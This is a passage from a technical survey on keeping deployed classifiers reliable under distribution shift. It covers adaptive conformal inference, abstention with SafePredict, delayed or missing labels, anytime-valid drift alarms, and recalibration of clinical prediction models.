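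Gibbs and Candès also bound the gap between the target and the current error rate, under stronger assumptions. The data come from a process that moves between hidden states, the scores and thresholds stay fixed, and ACI has run long enough to settle. If the ideal level moves by δ per step on average, and the error rate changes no faster than the level, the mean squared gap is at most

δ(1 + γ)/γ + γ/2.

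For δ = 0.0001, the best step is about 0.014 and the root-mean-square gap is at most 12 percentage points. This is a weak guarantee for the current case when the target error rate is only 10%.

Like ordinary coverage, the ACI guarantee is an average over all cases and does not apply to each class separately. An operator could keep a separate level for each class and update it only when a case of that class arrives. The proof then applies within each class, so each class has at most 21 misses more than its target. A class with 100 cases and a target of 10 misses could therefore still have 31.

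The long-run guarantee doesn't ensure useful sets either. A program that ignores its inputs, listing every class for nine of every ten cases and no class for the tenth, has 90% coverage. ACI is useful because it uses a real classifier's scores, but its guarantee holds even if those scores are poor.

In practice, the choice of score affected how much coverage varied. Gibbs and Candès predicted how much share prices would fluctuate, using scores that divided each prediction error by the predicted fluctuation. They reported results for four stocks, chosen from twelve because a fixed level clearly failed on them. With ACI, coverage over two-year periods stayed within the range that chance alone would produce. When they left out the division, coverage varied much more, because the typical score then changed with the state of the market.

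### Tuning the step and protecting shorter periods

The best step depends on how fast the data change, which the operator rarely knows. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), by the same two authors, runs several copies of ACI with different steps and gives more weight to those that have done well recently. It scores each copy by comparing its level with the highest level at which the set would still have contained the true class. With a 10% target, the penalty for a level that is too high is nine times the penalty for one that is too low by the same amount. The bounds apply to shorter intervals as well as the whole run, and they don't require a known rate of drift, a hidden-state model or a fixed prediction model.

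*Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) proposes adjusting past predictions and also describes modified versions of two other methods for choosing the step, SFOGD and SAOCP. SFOGD divides each step by the square root of the sum of past squared updates. After T cases with 10% misses, that divisor is about 0.3√T, so the steps keep shrinking and the method reacts slowly to a late change. SAOCP avoids this by starting a new copy of SFOGD at every case and combining the active copies according to their performance. Each copy has a limited lifetime, so at any time some have seen only recent data.

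Another approach is to keep the miss rate from ever exceeding its target, even temporarily. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) requires at most αt misses in the first t cases, for every t. With a 10% target, this allows no misses in the first nine cases and at most ten in the first 100. The cap holds for every data sequence, but the method must use larger sets to meet it. For independent cases from one distribution, under some further conditions, the total extra set size grows only like log T for one of the paper's algorithms. The cap still permits a run of misses after a long run of hits.

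When operators act on only some predictions, coverage among those predictions can be much lower than the 90% achieved overall. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) updates an ACI-type level for selected cases only. In the limit, this controls the probability of an error on the next selected case, given everything seen so far. According to the paper, a selective version of the several-steps method does not, because its threshold never converges.

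### SafePredict

Prediction sets deal with uncertainty by listing more classes. *SafePredict*, by Kocak, Ramirez and colleagues, instead lets the system abstain, and bounds the error rate among the answers it does give. The method can be added to any classifier and makes no assumptions about the data.

SafePredict answers each case with probability w and otherwise refuses. For a target error rate ε, it treats refusing as a competing strategy that costs ε every time, while answering costs 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 if it is right. After each case, it multiplies the odds of answering, w/(1 − w), by

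exp(η(ε − err)),

where η is a learning rate. With ε = 5%, 19 correct answers cancel one error. This is the ACI rule applied to the logarithm of the odds. After t cases, the odds equal their starting value multiplied by exp(η × (εt − errors so far)), counting the classifier's errors on refused cases too.

With the best learning rate, the expected number of errors among answered cases, divided by the expected number N of answers, is at most

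ε + 2(1 − ε)√(V ln(1/r)) / N.

Here r is the starting probability of refusal, and V is the sum of w(1 − w) over all cases, which is large if w is often far from both 0 and 1. With 5,000 expected answers, V = 500 and r = 50%, the error rate exceeds the target by at most 0.7 percentage points. Since V isn't known in advance, Kocak and colleagues start with a guess and double it when necessary, which raises the limit to 2.4 points. If the classifier's own long-run error rate is below the target, the expected number of refusals is finite.

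Suppose the classifier has a 1% error rate for 5,000 cases, which leaves it 200 errors below the 5% limit. If drift then raises its error rate to 20%, it uses up 15 of those spare errors per 100 cases. SafePredict therefore continues to answer most of the next 1,300 or so cases. The average error rate stays within the limit, but one in five answers during that period is wrong.

A bad start has the opposite effect. If the first 1,000 cases have a 20% error rate, the classifier is 150 errors over the limit. Even if its error rate then falls to 1%, SafePredict needs 3,750 more cases before it is again answering half of the cases it receives.

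To shorten this wait, Kocak and colleagues move a small share of the refusal probability to answering after each case. With a share of 0.0005 and η = 0.1, the wait falls to roughly 500 cases, though the system still answers 3% or 4% of cases during the bad period. This doesn't help with the first problem. A cap on the probability of answering would, but they set none because it would cause more refusals.

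One test of SafePredict used 10,000 handwritten digits and randomly swapped the labels' meanings after every 2,000. A common alternative, which refuses cases where the classifier has low confidence, failed to keep the error rate below 5%. SafePredict kept it below 5% but refused many more cases. The best results came from combining the two methods and restarting the classifier's training on the latest 200 cases whenever SafePredict refused almost everything.

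On a set of news articles, the classifier's own error rate never fell to the 5% target. SafePredict answered only about 16 of 10,000 cases, and its error rate on those was far above 5%. The guarantee allows this because its margin is wide when there are few answers.

### Late labels

The guarantees for ACI and SafePredict assume that each label arrives before the next case, but a biopsy result may take a week, and a customer may not notice a fraudulent payment for a month.

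If labels arrive D cases late, the staleness of a window estimate can grow by as much as DΔ. With Δ = 0.0001, a delay of 1,000 cases can add as much as 10 percentage points. AMRC would have to forecast its averages further ahead, which should widen its margins and raise its bound.

The effect of late labels on ACI depends on how the operator uses them. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) analyses a version in which a delay of 100 cases splits the data into 100 interleaved sequences. Case 101 uses the level from case 1, case 102 uses the level from case 2, and so on. Each sequence is an ordinary run of ACI, so it can have up to 21 extra misses. Together, the 100 sequences can have up to 2,100 extra misses, or 21 percentage points over 10,000 cases.

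*Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) instead keeps one level and updates it whenever a label arrives, discarding labels more than D rounds late. The main constants in its guarantee grow by a factor of D. In the example, this approach limits the extra misses to 20 + 0.9D, or 110 for a delay of 100. A single level therefore seems much better when delays are long, although it will also overshoot after a change because the labels for many misses can be pending at once.

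How much a delay matters depends on how long old errors remain informative. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the time it takes for dependence between cases to fade. This ratio predicted performance well in simulations where each error partly carried over to the next. It predicted overall performance less well when the data alternated between calm and volatile periods or switched between hidden states.

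The hard cap on misses also holds when labels are delayed, if each interleaved sequence has its own cap. But with a 10% target and 100 sequences, no miss is allowed in the first 900 cases, so nearly all of those sets would have to list every class. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) considers operators who cannot keep track of every pending case and so lose some labels.

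### Missing and selectively collected labels

Suppose the operator labels one case in ten, chosen at random. A window of m labels then spans 10m cases, so the drift per label is ten times as large. In the earlier example, the best window shrinks from 290 labels to 63, and the total error grows from 8.8 to 18.9 points.

*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) adapts ACI to this situation by dividing each step by the probability of seeing the label, so that the average update is the same as if every label were seen. If that probability is one in ten, a miss lowers the level by 0.045 instead of 0.0045. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) notes that the probability may vary with past data, and tracks its lowest value. If a kind of case is labelled only once in 100 times, each miss would lower the level by 0.45, which makes the sets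 very unstable.

The correction works only if the operator knows the labelling probabilities and they don't depend on whether the prediction was right. If errors are half as likely as correct answers to be labelled, because some fraud is never noticed, ordinary ACI brings the error rate among labelled cases to 10%, but the true error rate is 18%. If errors were twice as likely to be labelled, because customers complain, the true rate would be about 5% and the sets would be larger than necessary.

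Delays in labeling can cause the same bias. If customers confirm genuine payments within a day but report fraud after a month, the latest labels always make the classifier look better than it is. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves that a different kind of guarantee still holds when labels arrive late, but only if the delays are unrelated to the outcomes.

In some systems, the true class becomes known only if the prediction set contains it. A missing label then means the set missed the true class, so ACI can still update its level. But the operator never learns the scores of the missed cases, and refreshing the calibration set with only the remaining scores would underestimate the error rate. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) studies this setting for arbitrary data, whereas earlier methods assumed independent draws from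 one distribution.

SafePredict needs the true class even for cases it refuses. Often a person handles those cases and supplies the true class. But a bank that rejects a loan application never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. If SafePredict has stopped answering in such a setting, it receives no evidence that the classifier has recovered.

The opposite gap is common when experts handle only the refused cases and nobody checks the rest. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for prediction sets in which each case receives either a set or an expert's label, never both. The method sends cases to the expert at random and uses the resulting labels to estimate how each possible threshold would have performed. Its guarantee holds for any data sequence fixed in advance and counts each case sent to the expert as a miss.

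With 10,000 cases and 11 possible thresholds, the method sends about 460 cases to the expert on average, and its expected coverage is at most 19 points below a chosen level β. Even the highest setting, β = 100%, therefore guarantees only 81% expected coverage, and it does nothing to keep the sets small. With a million cases, the maximum shortfall drops to about 4 points. Skalse and colleagues also prove that a smarter choice of which cases to send can't improve the guarantee in the worst case, though it may help when the data have a usable pattern.

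## Detecting that a guarantee no longer holds

Many operators would rather leave a classifier alone until something goes wrong, so they need an alarm. They can monitor for changes in the data or for an error rate that exceeds its bound.

A change in the inputs and a broken guarantee can each occur without the other. When positives fell from 10% to 1% of cases, the error rate of the detector that catches 90% of positives and wrongly flags 2% of negatives improved from 2.8% to 2.1%, so the data had changed but a bound of 3% still held. In the payments example, the error rate rose from zero to 20% while the distribution of the inputs stayed the same. *MLDemon* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022) concludes that drift in the inputs is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in accuracy.

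### Why a daily test raises false alarms

The 5% false-alarm limit of an ordinary statistical test applies to a single test. An operator who runs one every day on fresh data has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm within two weeks, even if nothing has changed. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, report a 98.4% chance for 81 independent tests. Re-testing all the data collected so far causes fewer false alarms, because successive tests share most of their data, but 81 such tests still gave a false alarm in 23% of the paper's simulations. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that repeated testing on an endless stream will eventually give a false alarm.

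*Who Drifted* (2026) measured false alarms in systems where one language model grades another's answers. The usual check compares a window of recent scores with a baseline after every case. It raised false alarms on 75% of the drift-free streams from one data set and 67% of those from another.

Dividing the 5% among the days restores the limit but makes each test very strict. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) discusses a scheme in which the i-th test gets a share proportional to 1/i². The test on day 100 then has a false-alarm limit of 0.0003%.

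### Betting against the guarantee

A betting test can run after every case without such a correction. Suppose the guarantee is an error rate of at most 10%. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the true rate is 15%. Each error multiplies the wealth by 0.15/0.10, or 1.5, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.85/0.90, or 0.944. If the error rate is exactly 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.944 = 1, so the gambler breaks even on average. If the rate is lower, the gambler loses on average.

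Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, limits how often a gambler can get rich in a fair or unfavourable game:

P(wealth ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c.

An operator who raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. If the wealth reached 20 more than 5% of the time, a gambler who stopped there would have an average final wealth above 1, which is impossible in such a game. The cases don't have to be independent, as long as each has at most a 10% chance of error given everything that came before.

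Ten errors in 100 cases reduce the wealth to 0.34, while 20 errors raise it to 34 and set off the alarm. Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections*, approximates the average time to an alarm by ln(1/α)/γ, where α is the false-alarm limit and γ is the average growth of the logarithm of wealth per case. If the true error rate is r and the gambler bets on exactly that rate,

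γ = r ln(r/0.10) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/0.90).

When r = 15%, γ is 0.0122, so detecting the failure takes about 245 labelled cases, compared with about 20 when r = 30%.

Nobody knows r in advance, and a bad guess can delay the alarm or prevent it. A gambler who bets on 15% when the true rate is 30% needs about 37 cases to raise the alarm instead of 20. One who bets on 30% when the true rate is 15% will usually see the wealth shrink towards zero and may never raise the alarm. If the gambler splits the initial wealth equally between the two bets, the alarm takes on average about 300 cases when the true rate is 15% and about 24 when it is 30%.

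The gambler can also lose most of the wealth before the error rate rises. If the rate is 10% for 1,000 cases and then rises to 15%, the alarm takes about 1,100 further cases instead of 245. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure avoids this by starting a new gambler at every case and adding up their wealth. However, it no longer limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. It guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least c cases, where c is the alarm threshold. With c = 20,000, a rise to 15% takes roughly 810 cases to detect and a rise to 30% roughly 64, however late the change comes.

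### Tracking the error rate

The gambler took the 10% limit as given. In practice, developers have to estimate the source error rate, and they may be willing to tolerate a small increase. The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas allows for both:

1. From held-out source cases, compute an upper bound U on the source error rate that fails with probability at most δ₁.
2. After each labelled deployment case, compute a lower bound L on the average error rate so far. Use a bound that holds at all times simultaneously, except with probability δ₂.
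3. Raise the alarm when L exceeds U plus the tolerance.

The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ₁ + δ₂. This holds for any kind of shift, including one that never settles, provided the cases are independent and the lower bound allows for a changing error rate.

Suppose the developers saw 50 errors in 1,000 source cases, chose δ₁ = 2.5% and tolerate an increase of 5 percentage points. The exact binomial bound gives U = 6.5%, so the alarm goes off only with evidence that the average error rate is above 11.5%. An increase from 5% to 10% would count as harmless, even though the error rate would have doubled.

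Podkopaev and Ramdas tested several distortions of handwritten digit images, tolerating an increase of 10 percentage points in the error rate. Only moving the digits within the image was consistently harmful, although it was arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye. They also monitored prediction sets for small photographs, tolerating a 5-point drop in coverage. Of three levels of artificial fog, only the heaviest was consistently harmful.

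Because the method tracks an average over the whole deployment, a long period of low error can hide a later failure. If the error rate is 5% for 10,000 cases and then jumps to 20%, the average takes another 5,000 cases to reach 10%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every case, much like the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another version for sudden changes, with a shorter expected detection delay for larger increases in error.

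### Betting that the data have changed

A conformal test martingale applies the betting idea to the data instead of the error rate. A martingale is a process, like wealth in a fair game, whose expected next value equals its current one. Each new labelled case gets a score for how badly the model's prediction fits it, as in conformal prediction. The case's p-value is the share of cases so far with a score at least as high, with ties broken at random. If the cases are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

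The gambler bets that the p-values are not uniform, for example by multiplying the wealth by 1 + (0.5 − p) after each case. A p-value of 0.1, which marks an unusually bad fit, multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. The average factor is 1 when the p-values are uniform, so Ville's inequality applies.

In simulations, Podkopaev and Ramdas found that the martingales did not grow if a harmful shift was present from the first case, because the shifted cases were exchangeable with one another. Slow harmless drift and slow harmful drift produced similar wealth curves. Wealth can also fall again once the shifted data have become the norm. Starting with a calibration set from the source data avoids the first problem but not the other two.

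*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts to mild covariate shift and raises an alarm only when the adaptation fails. It runs two martingales, the first of which monitors only the inputs. When the first martingale's wealth passes a preset level, WATCH trains a classifier to distinguish deployment inputs from source inputs, and uses it to estimate how much more common each kind of input has become. The second martingale uses these estimates to weight the calibration scores. If its wealth still reaches the alarm level, the weights have not accounted for the change.

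Using data from a medical spending survey, Prinster and colleagues created a shift that raised the coverage of ordinary prediction intervals above its 90% target. The ordinary martingale still raised an alarm, while the weighted one adapted to the shift and raised none. On small photographs, the weighted martingale raised no alarm for mild and moderate brightness changes but did for the strongest one.

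They also compared detection delays after a harmful change in p(y|x), averaged over 200 runs:

| Data | WATCH | Risk tracking | WATCH, restarting version | Risk tracking, restarting version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The first two methods limited the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, and the restarting versions averaged at least 20,000 cases between false alarms. WATCH was three to five times as fast as risk tracking in the first comparison, but its advantage nearly disappeared on two of the three data sets in the second. The methods also test different claims, so an operator who cares only about the error rate may still prefer risk tracking.

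Together, the two martingales also give a rough diagnosis. If the weighted martingale raises an alarm but the inputs look unchanged, p(y|x) has probably changed. If both martingales raise alarms, Prinster and colleagues diagnose an extreme covariate shift. However, label shift usually changes both p(x) and p(y|x), so WATCH could mistake it for an extreme covariate shift. Poor weight estimates from the classifier may also cause an alarm on their own.

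The theorem behind WATCH's weighted test requires a condition that the first four versions of the paper omitted. A new case may depend on which cases came before it, but this dependence must not change with their order. Prinster and colleagues now give a three-case counterexample to the original statement. They say the experiments are unaffected because the condition holds automatically under the covariate-shift hypothesis that WATCH tests.

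### Alarms without labels

All of these tests need true labels. If only the class frequencies can change, an operator can watch the shares of predicted classes instead. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) develops a version of this approach for continuous monitoring. But this approach detects a change in frequencies, which may be harmless.

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues aim to detect harm without deployment labels. They train a second model, the error estimator, to predict the size of the first model's error on each case. Its predictions can be quite inaccurate, as long as it usually ranks large errors above small ones. They then use labelled source data to choose two thresholds, one for what counts as a high true error and one for the estimated error above which the monitor flags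 a case. Among the pairs for which fewer than 20% of flags are wrong, they take the one that catches the most high errors.

Suppose 10% of source cases have high errors. The monitor correctly flags 7.5% of all source cases and falsely flags 1.5%, for a total of 9%. In deployment, it flags 15% of cases. If false flags still make up at most 1.5% of all cases, at least 13.5% of deployment cases have high errors. The basic test compares this 13.5% with the source rate of 10%. A more sensitive version compares it with the 7.5% of source cases that were correctly flagged. Both tests allow for sampling error in a way that permits continuous monitoring.

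The limit on false alarms depends on the assumption that false flags have not become more common. In the experiments, this assumption held only about half the time, although violations were often smaller than one percentage point. The limit also doesn't protect against missed failures. In the payments example, the error estimator has the same inputs before and after the change, so its flags stay the same while the error rate rises to 20%.

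Amoukou and colleagues' main experiment generated more than 7,000 shifts from four data sets. They removed most examples of some group from the training data, then gradually reintroduced that group in deployment. Judged against the same test run on the true errors, their detector found 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Simply averaging the estimated errors found 67%, with 41% of alarms false. This design probably favours the method, because the failures were concentrated in a recognisable group and the researchers thinned out only the training data. The estimator could therefore learn from the calibration data where the model was weak.

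A more realistic test used US census data. Models trained to predict income in each state in 2014 were applied to other states and later years. The detector found 48% of harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. An alarm is therefore worth investigating, but because the detector missed about half of the harmful shifts, the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that none has occurred.

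### Adding a few labels

Even a few labels can remove the need for an assumption about the error estimator. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let another model label most cases, and use a small labelled sample to correct its bias. If the classifier appears to be wrong on 8% of cases according to the model's labels, and the true error rate in the labelled sample is 3 points higher than the model's labels suggest, the estimate is 11%. In its basic form, the estimate is

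average error by model labels + (average true error − average error by model labels, both on the labelled sample).

The estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the labelling model is. A good labelling model makes the estimate less noisy, so the lower bound rises sooner after a failure.

In the image experiment, each step brought one true label and 15 unlabelled cases, and the error rate passed its limit at step 600. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 760 and risk tracking with the labelled cases alone at about step 800, while a method without labels never raised it. In a question-answering test, the combined method raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for the labelled cases alone. These gains are useful but modest, and the tests allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, much more than many operators would accept.

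MLDemon uses unlabelled data to decide when to request labels. Ginart and colleagues assume that the data distribution changes by at most Δ per case, so accuracy can't change faster than that. The operator needs roughly 1/ε² labels to know the accuracy to within ε, and these remain useful for roughly ε/Δ cases. The share of cases to label is therefore about Δ/ε³. With Δ = 0.000001 and ε = 5 percentage points, that means 400 labels every 50,000 cases, or 0.8%. Halving ε raises the share to 6.4%.

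MLDemon starts from this regular schedule. After each batch of labels, it uses a linear regression to relate past changes in accuracy to an easily computed anomaly signal, such as a change in the model's confidence scores. If the signal has predicted accuracy well and now suggests that accuracy is stable, MLDemon postpones the next batch. It can also wait longer when accuracy is far from the level that matters. For example, if accuracy is 95% and can change by at most Δ = 0.000001 per case, it can't fall below 80% for at least 150,000 cases.

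Ginart and colleagues prove that in the worst case no policy can beat MLDemon by more than a logarithmic factor, counting both label costs and estimation errors. The plain schedule achieves the same worst-case rate, so the anomaly signal helps only when it is informative. A policy that buys labels only after the signal fires has no useful worst-case guarantee, since it may never buy any. They report that MLDemon outperformed earlier approaches on data sets with drift over time. Their proof assumes gradual drift, so it would not cover a sudden change such as a new scanner installed overnight.

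### Classic drift detectors

Older, simpler detectors such as the Drift Detection Method (DDM), from 2004, are still common. DDM tracks the error rate since its last restart and signals drift when that rate plus one standard error exceeds the lowest recorded rate by at least three standard errors. It repeats this check after every case without correcting for the number of checks, so the threshold doesn't limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Like the risk tracker, DDM reacts more slowly after a long stable period. It takes roughly 100 cases to detect a jump from 5% to 20% errors after 1,000 stable cases, and roughly 300 after 10,000.

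ADWIN, from 2007, keeps a window of recent errors and checks whether it can be split into an older and a newer part with clearly different averages. If it can, ADWIN drops old entries from the window. Its threshold limits the chance of doing this when the error rate hasn't changed (a false alarm) to a chosen δ at each step. With δ = 0.2%, the limits for 10,000 steps add up to 2,000%, so this guarantee gives no useful limit on the chance of at least one false alarm over those steps.

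Ackerman and colleagues criticise many drift detectors for failing to show that they control false alarms. A detector tested only on short streams may look reliable, yet average one false alarm per 100 cases. Their own monitor raises its threshold over time, so that the chance of a false alarm at the next case, given none so far, stays constant. Setting that chance to 0.02% gives an average of 5,000 cases between false alarms. (It monitors the model's confidence, so it needs no labels but can miss a change that leaves confidence unaffected.)

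A detector that rarely gives false alarms can still miss a small change. In *Who Drifted*, the Page–Hinkley test, a classic detector that adds up deviations from the average, gave false alarms on 8% and 3% of the streams without drift in two data sets. But it detected a subtle real change on only 8% of streams from one data set and 40% from the other.

Detectors based on the overall error rate are especially slow at the start of a drift. Suppose a new kind of fraud raises the error rate from 5% to 6%. Even a betting test tuned to exactly 6% needs about 3,000 labelled cases on average, including about 180 misclassified payments. A separate test for each class or customer group can react sooner if the errors are concentrated there, but the tests must share the false-alarm limit.

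### What an alarm should trigger

An alarm doesn't identify its cause, so the operator should first send the affected cases to people, if enough are available, and check the labels. In a system like the one in *Who Drifted*, the grader may have changed instead of the model it grades. In a hospital, a new edition of disease codes can similarly change the labels.

The next step is to label a fresh random sample. The cases that set off the alarm tend to overstate the new error rate, because an alarm is most likely when errors happen to cluster. Comparing error rates within each class with those in the source data then helps the operator choose a repair:

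| Result from the fresh labels | Response |
|---|---|
| Each class has its old error rate, but the class mix has changed | Estimate the new frequencies and correct the scores and weights |
| Error rates within classes have changed, but the scores are still informative | Compute new thresholds |
| Errors are concentrated in one of the classifier's answers | Replace the corrector for that answer |
| Valid prediction sets are too large, or the corrector rejects too much | Retrain, and compute a new guarantee on separate labels |
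| There is a new class, or errors are too costly to wait for a repair | Withdraw the classifier from the affected cases |

An operator can test a correction to the class frequencies before relying on it. In Choi's test, a gambler bets on the corrected probabilities against the old ones. After each labelled case, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by the probability that the corrected model gave to the true class, divided by the probability from the old model. If the old probabilities were right, the wealth would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, so reaching that level supports the correction. The operator has to choose the correction before seeing the test labels.

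If positives really had risen from 10% to 20%, the test would need about 270 labelled cases to confirm the correction for the 90%/2% detector. In the scanner example, extra false alarms made positives appear to have risen to 13%. Correcting for that apparent rise would make the predictions worse and shrink the gambler's wealth by about 0.8% per case. The test would be unlikely to confirm the correction, even though the flag rate on unlabelled cases seemed to support it.

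Choi warns that confirmation doesn't show that the proposed frequencies are exactly right, since another correction in the same direction might also pass. If the old probabilities were already inaccurate, the test can also favour a correction when nothing has shifted. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) applies the same idea to corrections more generally and includes a rule with two stopping boundaries, like the sequential test Abraham Wald published in 1945.

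After a repair, the operator has to restart the monitor with the new guarantee, and each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. If that chance is limited to 5% per restart, the limit on the chance of at least one false alarm over ten restarts is 50%. For a system that needs frequent repairs, it is therefore more useful to control the average time between false alarms.

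## Results on time-ordered and deployment data

Many of the tests described so far, such as those by Godau and colleagues on medical images and by Lee and colleagues on molecules, created label shift by resampling, which leaves p(x|y) unchanged. But p(x|y) may change too when a classifier moves to another hospital or stays in use for ten years.

*Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how neural networks cope with data that change over time, notes that the forms of drift seldom occur alone. *Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World Pharmaceutical Data* (2025) describes laboratory tests of candidate drugs in date order. The class ratios and the chemical make-up of the compounds both changed, and both changed most in the same group of tests. A new class ratio alone would alter the mix of compounds, so this pattern doesn't prove that the compounds within each class changed.

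### When classes and frequencies change together

*RLSbench* (2023) is the largest test of frequency correction under both kinds of change. It has 14 collections of images, texts and tables, whose source and deployment data come from different hospitals, regions, years or image styles. Class frequencies hardly differed between the source and deployment data, so the team resampled the deployment data to create frequency changes from mild to severe. The resulting 560 pairs of data sets combine these artificial frequency changes with mostly natural changes within classes.

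The team tried 13 popular ways of adapting a classifier with unlabelled deployment data. Most did better than an unadapted classifier when class frequencies stayed the same, but worse when the frequencies changed severely. To fix this, the team added two steps. During training, they drew equal numbers of cases from each class, using the network's own predictions as labels for the deployment data. After training, they estimated the new frequencies and corrected the class probabilities with Bayes' rule. Together, these steps often added 2 to 10 percentage points of accuracy when the frequencies changed greatly, and changed accuracy by less than half a point when they stayed the same.

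Correcting the final probabilities slightly hurt three of the methods when the frequency change was small or absent. The scanner example suggests why. With positives still at 10%, the label-shift formula gave 13%, so a correction would have done some harm. If positives had risen to 40% at the same time, the formula would have given 42%, much closer to the truth than the old 10%.

These results are averages, and *RLSbench* gives no bound on the error rate. The averages also depend on choices an operator would have to make without labels, such as when to stop training. Using deployment labels for that choice changed accuracy by about 2 points on images and 8 on tabular data, roughly as much as the correction itself added. *RLSbench* leaves open how label-shift estimators behave mathematically when the label-shift assumption fails.

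Later work has weakened the assumption more than it has tested it on natural data. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) lets class frequencies change differently in different groups, as when a disease becomes more common only among older patients. Within each combination of class and group, the distribution of the other features must still stay the same. Lecestre (2025), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, studies robustness mathematically for finite samples.

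The experiments in *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* use artificial distortions to change the classes slightly. The researchers considered using a real pair of photograph collections, but judged by eye that the two might differ too much to satisfy the assumption of a small change. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) proposes a new estimator and also tests it on artificial changes, made by randomly resampling the class frequencies. No large benchmark with natural changes in both the classes and their frequencies seems to have replaced *RLSbench*.

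### Recalibrating or retraining clinical models

Clinical researchers usually have labels, because hospitals record who died or was readmitted. They must decide how much of the model to update. Intercept recalibration adds one constant to the log-odds, as the label-shift correction does, but estimates it from new outcomes. Logistic recalibration also multiplies the log-odds by a slope. Retraining refits the whole model and needs many more labels. For the intercept alone, 1,000 patients are often enough. If 10% have the outcome, the standard error is about 0.1, so the correction to the odds is accurate to within about 20%.

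Sometimes the difference in frequency is obvious. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* concerns children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels that can damage the heart's arteries. The complication studied affected 2.4% of patients at one hospital and 9.7% at another, a 4.4-fold difference in odds. The researchers responded by recalibrating only the model's intercept.

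A small correction to a model can be enough even when many of the underlying associations have changed. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* analyses a registry of intensive care units in Silesia from 2010 to 2020. After adjustment for other factors, 15 of 37 associations with death differed significantly between periods. Yet a model fitted to earlier patients still ranked later ones well by risk of death, and only its calibration intercept shifted, while the slope stayed close to the ideal value of 1. The changes in individual associations had partly offset one another.

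*Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* also supports the simple repair, intercept recalibration, which gave consistent results across periods and regions. A model fitted only to data from the new setting was acceptable, but its results varied more in some places.

Frequent retraining may still be worthwhile where labels are easy to obtain. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* reports an average calibration error of 3.1% for a model retrained weekly and 5.2% for one never updated. The unchanged model's intercept was off by 0.32, which changes the odds by a factor of about 1.4. Recalibration could have removed that part of the error without retraining.

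*Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* tested a finished model on 152 later patients. Neither the frequency of severe thirst nor any of the six predictors differed significantly from the development data, and the model still ranked patients well. But its calibration slope was 0.58, so its predictions were much too extreme. Monitoring only the class frequencies and the inputs would not have revealed this. The cause may be overfitting rather than drift, since an overfitted model also has a slope below 1 on new patients.

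### Ten years of surgical predictions

The most detailed long-term evidence comes from US veterans' hospitals. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, using 172,345 operations from 2013. They then tracked the models' performance on 1.57 million operations from 2014 to 2023.

An ADWIN detector monitored the models' calibration errors and raised an alarm only when they grew. After an alarm, a statistical test on the recent cases in ADWIN's window determined whether to leave the model unchanged or apply one of three forms of recalibration. The procedure therefore required a label for every case, and each label became available about a month after the operation.

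Over the ten years, this led to two recalibrations of the mortality model, four of the pneumonia model and six of the readmission model. Calibration held steady in all three, but accuracy returned to its original level only for readmission. The other two may not have recovered because recalibration normally leaves the ranking of patients unchanged, so it can't fix a model that has become worse at ranking them.

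Even the success with readmission had a cost. The readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%, while the threshold for flagging a patient stayed at a predicted risk of 8.8%. The original model caught a growing share of readmissions, probably because it increasingly overstated the risk and so flagged more patients. Recalibration reduced that share to below its starting level. Accuracy improved all the same, because most patients are never readmitted and so most of the errors were false alarms. (In 2013, flagging nobody would have been about 91% accurate, compared with 68% for the model.)

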